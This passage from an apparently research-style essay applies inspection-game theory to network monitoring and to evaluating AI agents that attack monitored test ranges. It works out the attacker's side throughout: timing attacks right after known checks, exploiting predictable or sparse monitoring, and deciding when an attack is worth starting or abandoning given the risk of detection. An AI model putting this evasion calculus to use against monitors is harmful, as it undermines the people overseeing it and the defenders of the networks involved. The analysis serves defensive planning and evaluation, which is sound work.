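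Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, built a version for company networks. They too find that if the expected penalty is too small, every potential hacker attacks despite constant monitoring. Their model also includes honest users, who never attack whatever the payoffs. If potential hackers make up a smaller share of users than the equilibrium attack rate, random inspection costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm doesn't inspect and every potential hacker attacks.

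With the numbers above, this happens when fewer than 25 accounts in 1,000 belong to potential attackers, which is surely true at most companies. A security team therefore can't rely on picking accounts at random. It needs a low-effort way to decide which accounts are worth an analyst's time, and automatic alerts provide one.

### Adding false alarms

Suppose a program gives each account a suspicion score every night and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms, which are alerts about ordinary activity. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows the detection rate that goes with each false-alarm rate. For scores with a certain simple distribution, Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, derive the curve

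detection rate = (false-alarm rate)ʳ,

where *r* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *r* means a better detector. With *r* = 0.25, a program that flags 1% of innocent accounts catches 32% of attacks. One that flags 10% catches 56%.

This makes *d* partly the defender's choice. Suppose analysts investigate every alert and always recognise a real attack. To raise *d* to the threshold of two thirds, a detector with *r* = 0.1 has to flag 1.7% of innocent accounts, and one with *r* = 0.25 has to flag 20%. In a company with 10,000 accounts, the first would raise about 170 false alarms a night and the second nearly 2,000. If a new AI agent blends in well enough to push *r* from 0.1 to 0.25, the defender can in principle still deter attackers by lowering the alarm threshold and hiring many more analysts. A company that can't afford the extra analysts will lose this deterrent long before its software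 becomes unable to detect attacks.

False alarms take up analysts' time and can do other harm, such as locking an employee out of an account. Avenhaus adds a cost for this harm to the basic game. Even if inspecting were otherwise free, the equilibrium odds of an attack would be the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm, divided by *dR*. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a cost of 10 per false alarm give an attack rate of 2.4%, almost the same as if every inspection cost 1.

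The intruder can also influence the score. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, chapter 51 of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, start from the statistician's problem of deciding between two explanations of some data, here ordinary use and an attack. It becomes a game because an inspectee who wants to hide illegal actions can manipulate the data. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise the solution, which has two stages:

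1. Take the false-alarm rate as fixed and assume that an attack is under way. The inspector chooses the test that misses the fewest attacks when the inspectee conceals them as well as possible. Repeating this for every false-alarm rate gives a curve of worst-case detection rates.
2. Using this curve, the inspector chooses the false-alarm rate and the inspectee chooses how likely it is to break the rule at all.

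In the game, *d* should therefore be the detection rate against an attacker who is trying to stay hidden, because a rate measured against careless attackers will be too high.

Concealment may also have a downside for the attacker. In one version of *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), the defender may use any test that keeps false alarms below a fixed limit. The attacker chooses how its activity will look, and its payoff is the chance of going unnoticed minus an amount that depends on that choice. An intruder who copies ten files a night may look like any other employee, but will take months to steal what a less careful one could take in an hour. So when *d* falls because an agent is more careful, *G* may fall too, and the attack may not have become more profitable.

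### When an intrusion detection system helps a firm

A program that points analysts towards likely attacks can leave a firm worse off than having no such program, even if it costs nothing. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), by the same three authors as the 2002 model, finds that this can happen when the program's detection rate is below a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. The firm benefits only if the rate is above that value.

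Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu give the critical value explicitly. In the notation used here, it is *G*/(*G* + *L*), the same as the deterrence threshold. Their model assumes that an investigation always finds any intrusion. A firm without the system investigates users at random, while a firm with it can investigate users who triggered an alert at one rate and the rest at another. Putting the example's payoffs into their equilibrium gives the results below for two made-up settings, one below and one above the critical value of 67%.

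| | No system | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | – | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | – | 10% | 2% |
| Flagged users investigated | – | 83% | 100% |
| Other users investigated | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Users who attack | 2.0% | 0.25% | 3.8% |
| Firm's average loss per user | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.9 |

The quiet setting raises few false alarms but still makes the firm worse off. It misses half of all attacks, so investigating every alert isn't enough to deter hackers, and the firm must also investigate some unflagged users. Because the absence of an alert is mild evidence of innocence, investigating those users is worthwhile only when attacks are fairly common, so the attack rate rises until it reaches that level.

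Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu separate two effects of a detection system. It lets the firm target its investigations better, which always helps. It also changes hackers' behaviour, which helps the firm when the detection rate is above the critical value and hurts it when the rate is below. A firm that configures the system optimally is never worse off for having it. In the example, the firm could lower the alarm threshold until the detection rate passed 67%.

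The harmful case requires potential hackers who would not otherwise attack. If potential attackers are rare and all of them attack anyway, as can happen in the 2002 model, a detection system can't increase attacks and can only help find the attackers. This is probably the situation of most companies facing criminals abroad, who have little reason to fear prosecution. The warning about quiet settings seems more relevant to employees, who know the firm's habits and have a job to lose.

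### Announcing the inspection rate

The firm with the quiet detector would do better if it could make a binding promise to keep investigating unflagged users. Without one, it has no reason to investigate them when attacks are rare. Game theorists call the ability to make such a promise "commitment". An inspector who has it can announce a random schedule, revealing how often inspections happen but not when.

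In the first example, suppose the defender announces that it will inspect on 84% of nights, slightly more than *q*\* = 0.83. The attacker would now lose a little on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. The defender loses 0.84 a night to inspections and nothing to attacks, compared with a total of 2.5 a night without commitment. The defender loses less by committing whenever inspection can deter attacks. Inspecting at the rate *q*\* means a loss of *q*\**c* a night, while the loss without commitment is *a*\**D* = *cD*/(*dR*), which is larger because *q*\* is below 1 and *D* is at least as large as *R*.

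Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that the result extends to a longer game, based on one by Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. An inspector who can commit uses the same random schedule as one who can't. But when the inspector commits, the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them, so the inspector is better off. Avenhaus similarly finds that an inspector who credibly announces a false-alarm rate should choose the lowest one that makes illegal behaviour unprofitable.

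Commitment also resolves most of the puzzle about penalties. Doubling *L* lowers the inspection rate needed to deter attacks from 0.83 to 0.63, and the committed defender benefits from inspecting less. Commitment doesn't help a defender below the deterrence threshold, though, because deterrence would require an inspection rate above 1.

The hard part is making the announcement believable. Once attacks have stopped, every inspection finds nothing, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cancel a few. Attackers who expect this won't be deterred. A company could take the decision away from the manager by having software choose accounts at random and start the inspections automatically, or by paying an outside firm to do a fixed number.

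A test network with monitoring software resembles a committed defender, because its builders set the rules before the agent starts and the monitoring doesn't decrease when attacks become rare. The evaluator can therefore use the attacker's average payoff at the monitoring level the builders chose, *G* − *qd*(*G* + *L*), without working out *a*\*.

### Doubts about the equilibrium

The deterrence threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing either value. This is useful because a hospital, for example, can't look up what its patient records are worth to a criminal or what that criminal would lose by getting caught. Constant inspection deters an attacker if *L*/*G* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. With *d* = 0.8, it deters anyone who stands to lose more than a quarter of what they might gain, but with *d* = 0.5 they must stand to lose more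 than they might gain. Readers can then judge which attackers fit that description.

Some inspection games can be solved without knowing the players' payoffs. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada points out that if a violation is certain to happen and the two sides care only about how long it goes undetected, their best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, which an evaluator can try to measure. Analysing deterrence still requires the payoffs, so these games are more useful for planning inspections than for predicting whether anyone will attack.

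Another objection is that attackers don't calculate their best strategy. A teenager with a stolen password and an AI agent may have no idea how often the company checks its accounts. This is a good reason to doubt *a*\* as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt *q*\*. Reckless people may still attack, but if the defender inspects at the rate *q*\*, an attack gains nothing on average, whether or not the attacker has thought about it.

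People may also end up near the equilibrium by copying each other. In the models of Kolokoltsov and colleagues and of Ishikawa and Fontanari, people switch to whatever seems to be working for others instead of calculating their best choice. With very large populations, crime and inspection rates in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model cycle indefinitely. Crime rises, inspections increase, crime falls, inspections decrease, and crime rises again. Their equations imply that the average inspection rate over a full cycle still equals the equilibrium rate, because crime can only return to its starting level if its average payoff equals that of honesty. The inspection rate measured in a single month could be far from that average.

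Small populations depart further from the equilibrium. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, chance events widen the cycles until everyone on one side is doing the same thing. High penalties then suppress crime, contrary to the standard result, and so do penalties barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime is most likely to take over when penalties are between these two levels. When inspectors are very scarce, penalties stop mattering, and crime that starts out rare eventually takes over.

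This happens partly because people in the simulation only copy strategies that somebody is already using, so crime can never return once the last criminal stops. Hacking has a steady supply of newcomers, so it seems unlikely to die out permanently. The simulations still give another reason not to treat *a*\* as a forecast, especially for a company that only a handful of capable groups would ever target.

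Evidence from real inspections is mixed too. Avenhaus compared the model with ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where it predicts that the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine. The actual figures roughly agreed. The model also predicts that fines just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Inspectors were therefore catching about half as many fare dodgers as expected. Avenhaus's main explanation is that the checks weren't really random, and that regular dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A security team that reviews logs only during office hours gives an intruder the same kind of advantage, because the intruder can wait until evening and face a much lower *q* than the team's average.

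## Repeated attempts, limited inspections and time to detection

An intruder can take advantage of a predictable security team by waiting for the right moment, but it cannot wait in the single-night game. With a stolen password that works for weeks, the intruder can choose which night to act. The security team has to spread a limited number of checks over all those nights without knowing which one the intruder will choose.

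### A few checks spread over many nights

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, Dresher (1962) modeled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, this was probably the first real inspection game in the open literature.

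The game takes place on a company network over *n* nights. The defender has *m* checks, and the intruder attacks at most once. A check on the night of the attack always catches it. The defender scores +1 for catching the attack, −1 for missing it and 0 if there is no attack, and the intruder scores the opposite. The intruder sees each check after it happens, so both players know how many nights and checks remain.

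Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the defender's average score when both play as well as they can. If no checks remain, the intruder attacks freely and *v* = −1. If there are enough checks for every remaining night, the intruder stays away and *v* = 0. In all other cases, tonight's choices lead to one of four scores for the defender:

| | Intruder attacks | Intruder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | +1 | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) |
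| Defender does not check | −1 | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) |

When the intruder waits, the players face the same game again with one night fewer, and with one check fewer if the defender used one. The defender checks with whatever probability makes attacking and waiting equally good for the intruder, which gives

*v*(*n*, *m*) = [*v*(*n* − 1, *m*) + *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / [2 + *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)].

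With one check in two nights, the two later values are *v*(1, 1) = 0 and *v*(1, 0) = −1, so *v*(2, 1) = −1/3. With one check in three nights they are −1/3 and −1, so *v*(3, 1) = (−4/3)/(8/3) = −1/2. Dresher found the general solution:

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

For two nights this is −1/(1 + 2), and for three it is −2/(1 + 3), in agreement with the recursion. For a week, the formula gives:

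| Checks in seven nights | Chance of a check on the first night | Defender's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Four checks in seven nights cover 57% of them. In the single-night game, with equal gains and losses and checks that never fail, 50% coverage would deter an attack. Here the intruder still gains 0.15 on average because it can count the checks and attack once they become scarce. If the defender instead picked four of the seven nights at random and kept the checks hidden, any attack would have a 57% chance of being checked, and the intruder would lose 1/7 on average. Avenhaus and Krieger show that an inspectee always gains more when both sides decide step by step than when both fix their plans in advance. A security team should therefore hide its checks as well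 as randomise them. An intruder who can read the team's messages or see analysts log in can count checks just as Dresher's inspectee does.

Real checks also miss attacks. In the two-night game, if a check misses one attack in five, the defender's score drops from −0.33 to −0.38. If checks miss more than half of attacks, the intruder gains on average from attacking even on a night when a check is certain. This is the same deterrence threshold as in the single-night game when gains and losses are equal.

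### Several thefts by the same intruder

The intruder in Dresher's game attacks once, but someone inside a network may copy files every night. Von Stengel's game allows up to *k* violations. The inspectee keeps the reward from each successful violation, and the game ends when the inspector catches one.

With one check in three nights and equal rewards and penalties, an intruder who wants to steal twice gains 3/4 on average, compared with 1/2 for one who wants to steal once. The intruder who wants to steal twice is also more likely to act on the first night (a 5/12 chance, compared with 1/4). The defender's best plan is the same in both cases and starts with a 1/4 chance of a check on the first night. The defender therefore doesn't need to know how many thefts have already gone unnoticed, which a security team usually can't know.

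This result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. Hacking may not meet that condition, because an intruder that risks exposing the same exploit every night has no more to lose on the night it goes for the most valuable files than on any other. The defender would then benefit from knowing how far the intruder has got.

The proportional case includes an intruder whose only loss from getting caught is the chance to continue. The defender should then be equally likely to check on any night. With *m* checks over *n* nights, an intruder who steals as often as possible will complete (*n* − *m*)/(*m* + 1) thefts on average. Over a week, that is 3 thefts with one check, 1.7 with two and 1 with three, so each additional check prevents fewer thefts than the one before.

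### How long an intruder stays hidden

Nuclear inspectors distinguish the goal of detecting a violation before some critical time has passed from the goal of detecting it as early as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger trace the first goal to the time it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's figures for this time range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. In a network, a gang that wants to encrypt a company's files has to stay hidden only until it has done so, while a spy who copies messages every day benefits from each extra day undetected.

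In games with the second goal, the inspectee's payoff is the time between violation and detection. If the violation is breaking into a network, this time is called dwell time. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, worked out how to schedule a fixed number of hidden inspections to minimize the expected loss when the violation starts at the worst time for the inspector.

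Suppose a team makes one secret check during a 30-day period, and a thorough audit on day 30 finds any intruder the check has missed. If the team always checked on day 15, an intruder could enter just afterwards and stay for 15 days, so the timing of the check has to be random. An intruder who could enter on day *t* might instead wait a moment. Waiting normally shortens the stay by that moment, but if the check happens during it, the intruder goes undetected until the audit, gaining 30 − *t* days. These effects balance if the chance of a check per day is 1/(30 − *t*).

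These chances, starting from day 0, add up to 1 by day 19, or 30 × (1 − 1/*e*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the team never checks later than that. An intruder who enters on day 19 stays for the remaining 11 days, and the average stay is the same for any earlier entry, so the expected dwell time is 30/*e*, or about 11 days. In equilibrium, the intruder enters immediately with 37% probability and never enters after day 19.

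More checks shorten this time, and hidden checks do better than visible ones. These are the expected dwell times over 30 days according to the solutions in Avenhaus and Krieger:

| Checks before the final audit | Hidden from the intruder | Visible to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 days | 15.0 days |
| 2 | 6.4 days | 10.0 days |
| 3 | 4.5 days | 7.5 days |
| 10 | 1.5 days | 2.7 days |

For large *k*, the time with *k* hidden checks is close to 30/(2*k* + 2/3) days, compared with 30/(*k* + 1) days for visible ones. Hiding the checks therefore shortens the time almost as much as doubling the number of visible checks would.

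The schedule is easy to use because one random number sets the times of all the checks. For a single check, the team draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and checks 30 × (1 − *e*⁻ᵁ) days after the start. A draw of 0.5 puts the check at about 11.8 days. With two checks, the same draw puts them at about 6.5 and 19.4 days.

Restricting a team to checks at a fixed hour each day increases the expected dwell time only slightly over a long period. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solved the version with one check and a limited number of possible times. With 30 possible times in a 31-day period, the expected dwell time is 11.7 days, compared with 11.4 days if the team can check at any moment. The increase is proportionally larger with fewer possible times: with two in a three-day period, the expected dwell time is half the period.

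Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended the game with one hidden check to include missed violations and false alarms. If the check finds an intruder 80% of the time, their solution gives an expected dwell time of 13.5 days in a 30-day period. Adding a 10% false-alarm rate raises this to 13.7 days. False alarms help an intruder who has not yet started, because they reveal that the only check is over and the intruder can start at once.

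The final audit is the least realistic part of these models. Nuclear plants take a full inventory at the end of the year, but few companies have a procedure certain to find an intruder. Without one, some intruders will stay much longer than the table suggests.

Dwell time also affects whether an attack is worth starting. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) let the inspectee's payoff grow with each day of undetected activity and include both missed detections and false alarms. For a model of this type with one visible check and no false alarms, Avenhaus finds that the inspectee acts illegally when the expected gain before detection exceeds the fixed cost of detection. If the check is made within a 30-day period and detects an intrusion 80% of the time, expected dwell time is 16.7 days. An intruder who gains $1,000 a day should therefore stay away if discovery would cost more than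 about $16,700.

### When control changes hands unseen

Those games end when an inspection finds the intruder. But a company can also remove intruders without knowing they are there, for instance by changing every password or restoring servers from clean copies, and the intruders can later break in again. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a contest for a shared resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost, and neither knows who has control until they move. A player's benefit is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

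The best timing depends on what the opponent can observe. Van Dijk and colleagues compared schedules that have the same average rate of moves and draw the gaps between moves independently from one distribution. If neither player gets any information during the game, moving at regular intervals from a random starting point is best. But if the attacker learns when the defender last moved, a regular schedule works badly because the attacker can strike just after each reset. The defender can instead move at random times, with the same chance of moving at every moment. Knowing when the last reset happened then no longer helps the attacker, whose best response is to move at regular intervals.

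The same trade-off applies to a team looking for signs of an attack in progress. Suppose the team makes one check a day on average and an attack takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. If a check catches any attack that is under way, the chances of catching this one are:

| Timing of checks | Attacker knows nothing about the timing | Attacker knows when the last check happened |
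|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours, from a random start | 64% | 0% |
| Random, with the same chance at every moment | 47% | 47% |

The regular schedule is better until the attacker finds out when one check happens. The attacker can then start right after the next check and finish more than eight hours before the following one. The random schedule gives up some detection to protect against this. An evaluator who builds a monitored range should therefore record whether the agent could see the defender's checks, because the same schedule could catch most attacks in one test and none in another.

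van Dijk and colleagues also show that a defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up. An attacker who knows the timing of regular resets can take over just after each one and keep control until the next. If taking over costs as much as ten days of control are worth, resets more frequent than every ten days make this unprofitable. An attacker who doesn't know the timing keeps control for only half an interval on average, so resets need only be more frequent than every 20 days.

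Cheap AI agents make this defence harder. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168. If control of a system is worth $1,000 a day, the defender would have to reset it every four hours to discourage an informed attacker on cost alone. But FlipIt assumes that takeovers are instant, and an agent that needs 15 hours to break in may not finish between resets. The agent's low cost matters most when it can reuse the same route after a reset.

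### When an attack is worth starting

FlipIt penalizes the attacker for every move, but in most attacks the attacker loses more by getting caught. The campaign formula can include this loss. The resulting rule follows easily from combining the work on pass@k with the work on inspection games, though neither contains it.

Let *G* now be the value of the objective itself, so that the chance of success, *p*, is separate from it. As in the campaign formula, *d* is the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, and the attacker then loses *L*. The first attempt gains *pG* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*dL*, so an attack is worth starting only if

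*pG* > (1 − *p*)*dL*.

If *p* and *d* stay constant, an attacker whose first attempt fails without detection is in the same position as before the attempt. If the first attempt was worthwhile, so is the next, and the attacker should continue until it succeeds or the defender stops it.

For the noisy model A, with *p* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.50, the rule is 0.30*G* > 0.35*L*. A is worth using only if *L* is below 0.86*G*. For the quieter model B, with *p* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.05, the limit is 3.5*G*. With *G* = 100 and no limit on attempts, an attacker can expect these average payoffs:

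| Loss if caught, *L* | Using A | Using B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 78 |
| 50 | 19 | 67 |
| 100 | not worth starting | 56 |
| 200 | not worth starting | 34 |
| 400 | not worth starting | not worth starting |

These figures assume full monitoring. If the defender inspects only a share *q* of attempts, *qd* replaces *d*. When *L* equals *G*, inspecting at least 86% of attempts deters an attacker who uses A, but even inspecting every attempt doesn't deter one who uses B. Pass@k ranks A above B for any limited number of attempts, yet under full monitoring a calculating attacker would use only B when *L* is between 0.86*G* and 3.5*G*.

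The right-hand side of the rule should also include the cost of computing, but for a valuable target this cost is small enough to leave out.

### When an attacker should give up

In most attacks, the chance of success does not stay the same from one attempt to the next. After several failures, an attacker has reason to suspect that the target has no weakness the agent can exploit. As failures accumulate, the expected benefit of another attempt falls, but each attempt still risks detection.

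Suppose there is an even chance that the target has a usable weakness. If it does, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and if it doesn't, no attempt can succeed. After *j* failures, the chance that the weakness exists is

0.7ʲ / (1 + 0.7ʲ),

because a target with the weakness survives *j* attempts with probability 0.7ʲ, while a target without it always does. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Let *G* = *L* = 100 and *d* = 0.05.

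| Failures so far | Chance that a weakness exists | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Average payoff of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.124 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.099 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.077 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.058 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.043 | −0.5 |

The attacker should stop after five failures. Continuing in the hope of better odds is pointless, because each further failure lowers the chance of success again.

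On the first attempt, this attacker has the same *p* and *d* as one who uses model B, but B's chances stay constant, so an attacker who uses B should never give up. A single measurement of *p* and *d* can't distinguish the two attackers, so an evaluator also needs to know whether success becomes less likely after repeated failures against the same target.

The stopping point also depends on the stakes. If *L* is twice *G*, the attacker should stop after three failures, and doubling *d* has the same effect. If *L* is half of *G*, it should continue until the seventh failure. An attacker with nothing to lose only has to stop because of time or money, not detection. The attacker has reason to stop sooner if the defender becomes more alert after each failure.

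Failures can also improve an attacker's chances, as when Wei and colleagues' agent revised its instructions after reading the record of a failed attempt. A first attempt may then be worth making even if it would lose on average by itself. Suppose the first attempt has a 4% chance of success but teaches the agent enough to raise that chance to 30% on every later attempt. With the same stakes and *d* = 0.05, the first attempt alone loses 0.8 on average, but the whole campaign gains about 71. The rule of comparing the next attempt's gain and loss works only when the chances don't improve.

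Most tests run every agent until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. In the example with the uncertain weakness, such a test would give different results depending on how many attempts the budget allowed:

| Maximum attempts | pass@k | Campaign success | Detected and stopped | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 18.8 |
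| 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 30 increases the campaign's chance of success by only 6 percentage points, but it nearly triples the chance of detection and eliminates almost all of the attacker's expected profit. A test that allows 30 attempts would therefore slightly overstate how often a careful attacker succeeds and greatly overstate how often it is caught. If the evaluator subtracted points for detection, the agent would look almost useless, even though an attacker who stopped it after five failures would do well.

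If the evaluator records the result of each attempt in order, it can later work out what would have happened if the attempts had stopped earlier. These records can't show whether the agent would have chosen to stop. To find that out, the evaluator has to tell the agent the reward for success and the penalty for detection, and allow it to abandon the attack.

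## Estimating detection rates from real intrusions and tests

Whether an attack is worth starting, and when to abandon it, depends heavily on *d*, the chance that a defender detects the attack and stops it. No published figure measures *d* directly, but evaluators can learn something about it from two kinds of data. Firms that investigate break-ins publish how long intruders went unnoticed, and researchers publish how many attack methods set off security products. The figures on time are especially easy to misuse for an agent that can finish an intrusion in an afternoon.

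### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is the time an intruder is present before being noticed, was 14 days. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get access by taking remote jobs under false identities instead of breaking in.

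Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. In the rest, an outsider or the attacker told them about the intrusion. Attackers announce themselves most often in ransomware cases, where they encrypt the victim's files and demand money to restore them. The last column of the table gives the median dwell times for the previous year, as reported in *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

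| Source of the first warning | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% | 10 days |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 5 days |

The overall median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015, according to the security-news site Fixed Intel, to 10 in 2023. It rose to 11 in 2024, which Mandiant (2025) called the first increase since its reports began in 2010, and then to 14. Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall, and ransomware may explain some too, because a ransom demand ends the dwell time even if nobody was monitoring. Mandiant thinks the recent rise reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Defenders haven't necessarily got worse, since the share of intrusions that organisations found themselves rose in the same year, from 43% to 52%.

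An evaluator estimating *d* shouldn't count ransom notes as detections, because an attack has usually succeeded by the time the gang announces itself. A police warning that a company's files are for sale also comes too late to stop the theft.

Mandiant can't count intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose 30% of intrusions are never discovered, and the rest have the same chance of discovery each day, with a median time to discovery of 14 days. The median for all intrusions would then be about 25 days.

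The starting date of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. Organisations that delete their logs after the standard 90 days often can't tell how such an intruder first got in. An investigator who dates the intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry will underestimate how long it lasted.

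Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of companies, and figures from the British security company Sophos indicate that the mix of clients can change the median dwell time substantially. Sophos responds to emergencies for some clients and monitors the networks of others. The median dwell time in its data fell from 4 days to 2 in 2024, mainly because it added the monitored clients, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID’s Top Risks* (2025). For the emergency clients alone, Sophos (2025) gave a median of 7 days.

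A year later, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reported a median of 3 days over 661 cases, with 5 days for emergency clients and 2 for monitored ones. Of these clients, 84% have fewer than 1,000 employees. Monitoring must explain some of the gap between 5 days and 2, but companies that pay for monitoring may also be more careful in other ways, and monitoring teams pick up small incidents that would never lead to an emergency call.

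### Turning a median into a chance of detection

To use these medians for an attack of a given length, an evaluator needs the hazard rate, the chance of detection per unit of time for an intruder who is still hidden. If this rate is constant at *h* per day, the share of intruders still hidden after *t* days is e⁻ʰᵗ. At the median *m*, half of them are still hidden, so e⁻ʰᵐ = 1/2 and

*h* = ln 2 / *m* = 0.693 / *m*.

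A median of 14 days gives *h* = 0.0495, or about 5% a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes, or 0.22 days. At this rate, the chance of detection during the run would be 1 − exp(−0.0495 × 0.22), or about 1%. The next table gives the chance of detection for other medians and for the model's median run of 15.4 hours.

| Median dwell time | Cases | Chance per day | Chance in 5 hours 18 minutes | Chance in 15.4 hours |
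|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Mandiant, espionage | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 14 days | Mandiant, all | 4.8% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 days | Sophos, emergency clients | 13% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| 2 days | Sophos, monitored clients | 29% | 7.4% | 20% |

Even the 1.1% overstates the chance that victims would detect an intrusion themselves, since it includes warnings from outsiders and attackers. If each of these three sources of discovery has a constant hazard rate, the rates are proportional to their shares of cases. The organisations' own share is 52%, so their rate would be 0.52 × 0.0495, or 2.6% a day, which gives a 0.6% chance of detection over the fastest run.

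A constant detection rate doesn't fit the data very well. With a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 400 would last longer than 122 days, yet half of Mandiant's espionage cases did. Intruders evidently differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose 48% of them are noisy, with a median of 3 days, and 52% are quiet, with a median of 122 days. The overall median is still 14 days, but the chance of detection in the first 5 hours 18 minutes is 5.0% for a noisy intruder and 0.1% for a quiet one, so the average of 2.4% isn't accurate for either group. An evaluator would have to know which group an AI agent belongs to before choosing a rate, and one reason for running the test is to find that out.

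### Counting actions instead of days

Measuring detection risk per day causes a larger error. A human intruder sleeps, works on other victims and may leave a stolen login unused for a week, while an agent can issue commands without a break. Monitoring software mostly reacts to what an intruder does, so an agent that does two weeks of a human's activity in five hours may set off most of the alerts the human would have.

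Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to detection and a response. The chance that the defender stops the agent is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%,

however long the agent takes. That is more than thirty times the estimate from calendar time.

The 14-day median is compatible with both answers. If a typical human intruder takes 500 actions in 14 days, the hazard rate is ln 2 / 500 per action, or 0.14%. An agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon would then have a 50% chance of discovery. If the human takes 5,000 actions in that time, the agent's chance of discovery over the same 500 actions would be 7%. Mandiant doesn't publish how many actions its intruders took, and without that number an evaluator can't apply Mandiant's figures to an agent that works much faster than a person.

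Some of the risk does depend on time, such as when a team checks its servers every Monday. An evaluator can include both kinds of risk by giving each hour a hazard rate *h* and each action a hazard rate *a*. The chance of detection over *T* hours and *N* actions is then 1 − exp(−(*hT* + *aN*)). If *h* is set from the 14-day median and *a* is 0.1%, a run of 500 actions over 5 hours 18 minutes has a 40% chance of detection, nearly all of it from the actions.

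Actions also differ in risk. If an agent takes 500 actions, and ten of them each carry a 5% chance of detection while the rest carry none, it will be detected about 40% of the time. The result is about the same if all 500 carry a 0.1% chance. But in the first case, an agent that found a way to manage without the ten risky actions would avoid nearly all of the risk. An average rate per action hides this difference, so the evaluator should record the rate for each type of action.

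Calculating the 39% also required assuming that each action has its own independent chance of detection. Detection rules often don't work that way, because an agent can repeat an action 500 times without raising an alert if no rule covers it. As an extreme example, suppose 1% of networks have a rule that catches one action in ten and the rest have no rule at all. The average chance per action is still 0.1%, but an attack of 500 actions would be detected on only about 1% of networks. A rate averaged over many companies therefore tends to overstate the chance that a long attack on one of them will be detected.

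Runs on a monitored range can supply the missing data. If the detection rate per action is roughly constant, the best estimate is the number of detections divided by the number of actions in all runs, including undetected ones. Suppose defenders stop four of ten runs after those four have taken 1,100 actions in total, and the other six finish unnoticed after 500 actions each. The estimate is 4/4,100, or about 0.1% per action. Leaving out the six unnoticed runs would give 4/1,100, which is almost four times as high. Mandiant's data similarly leave out undiscovered intrusions.

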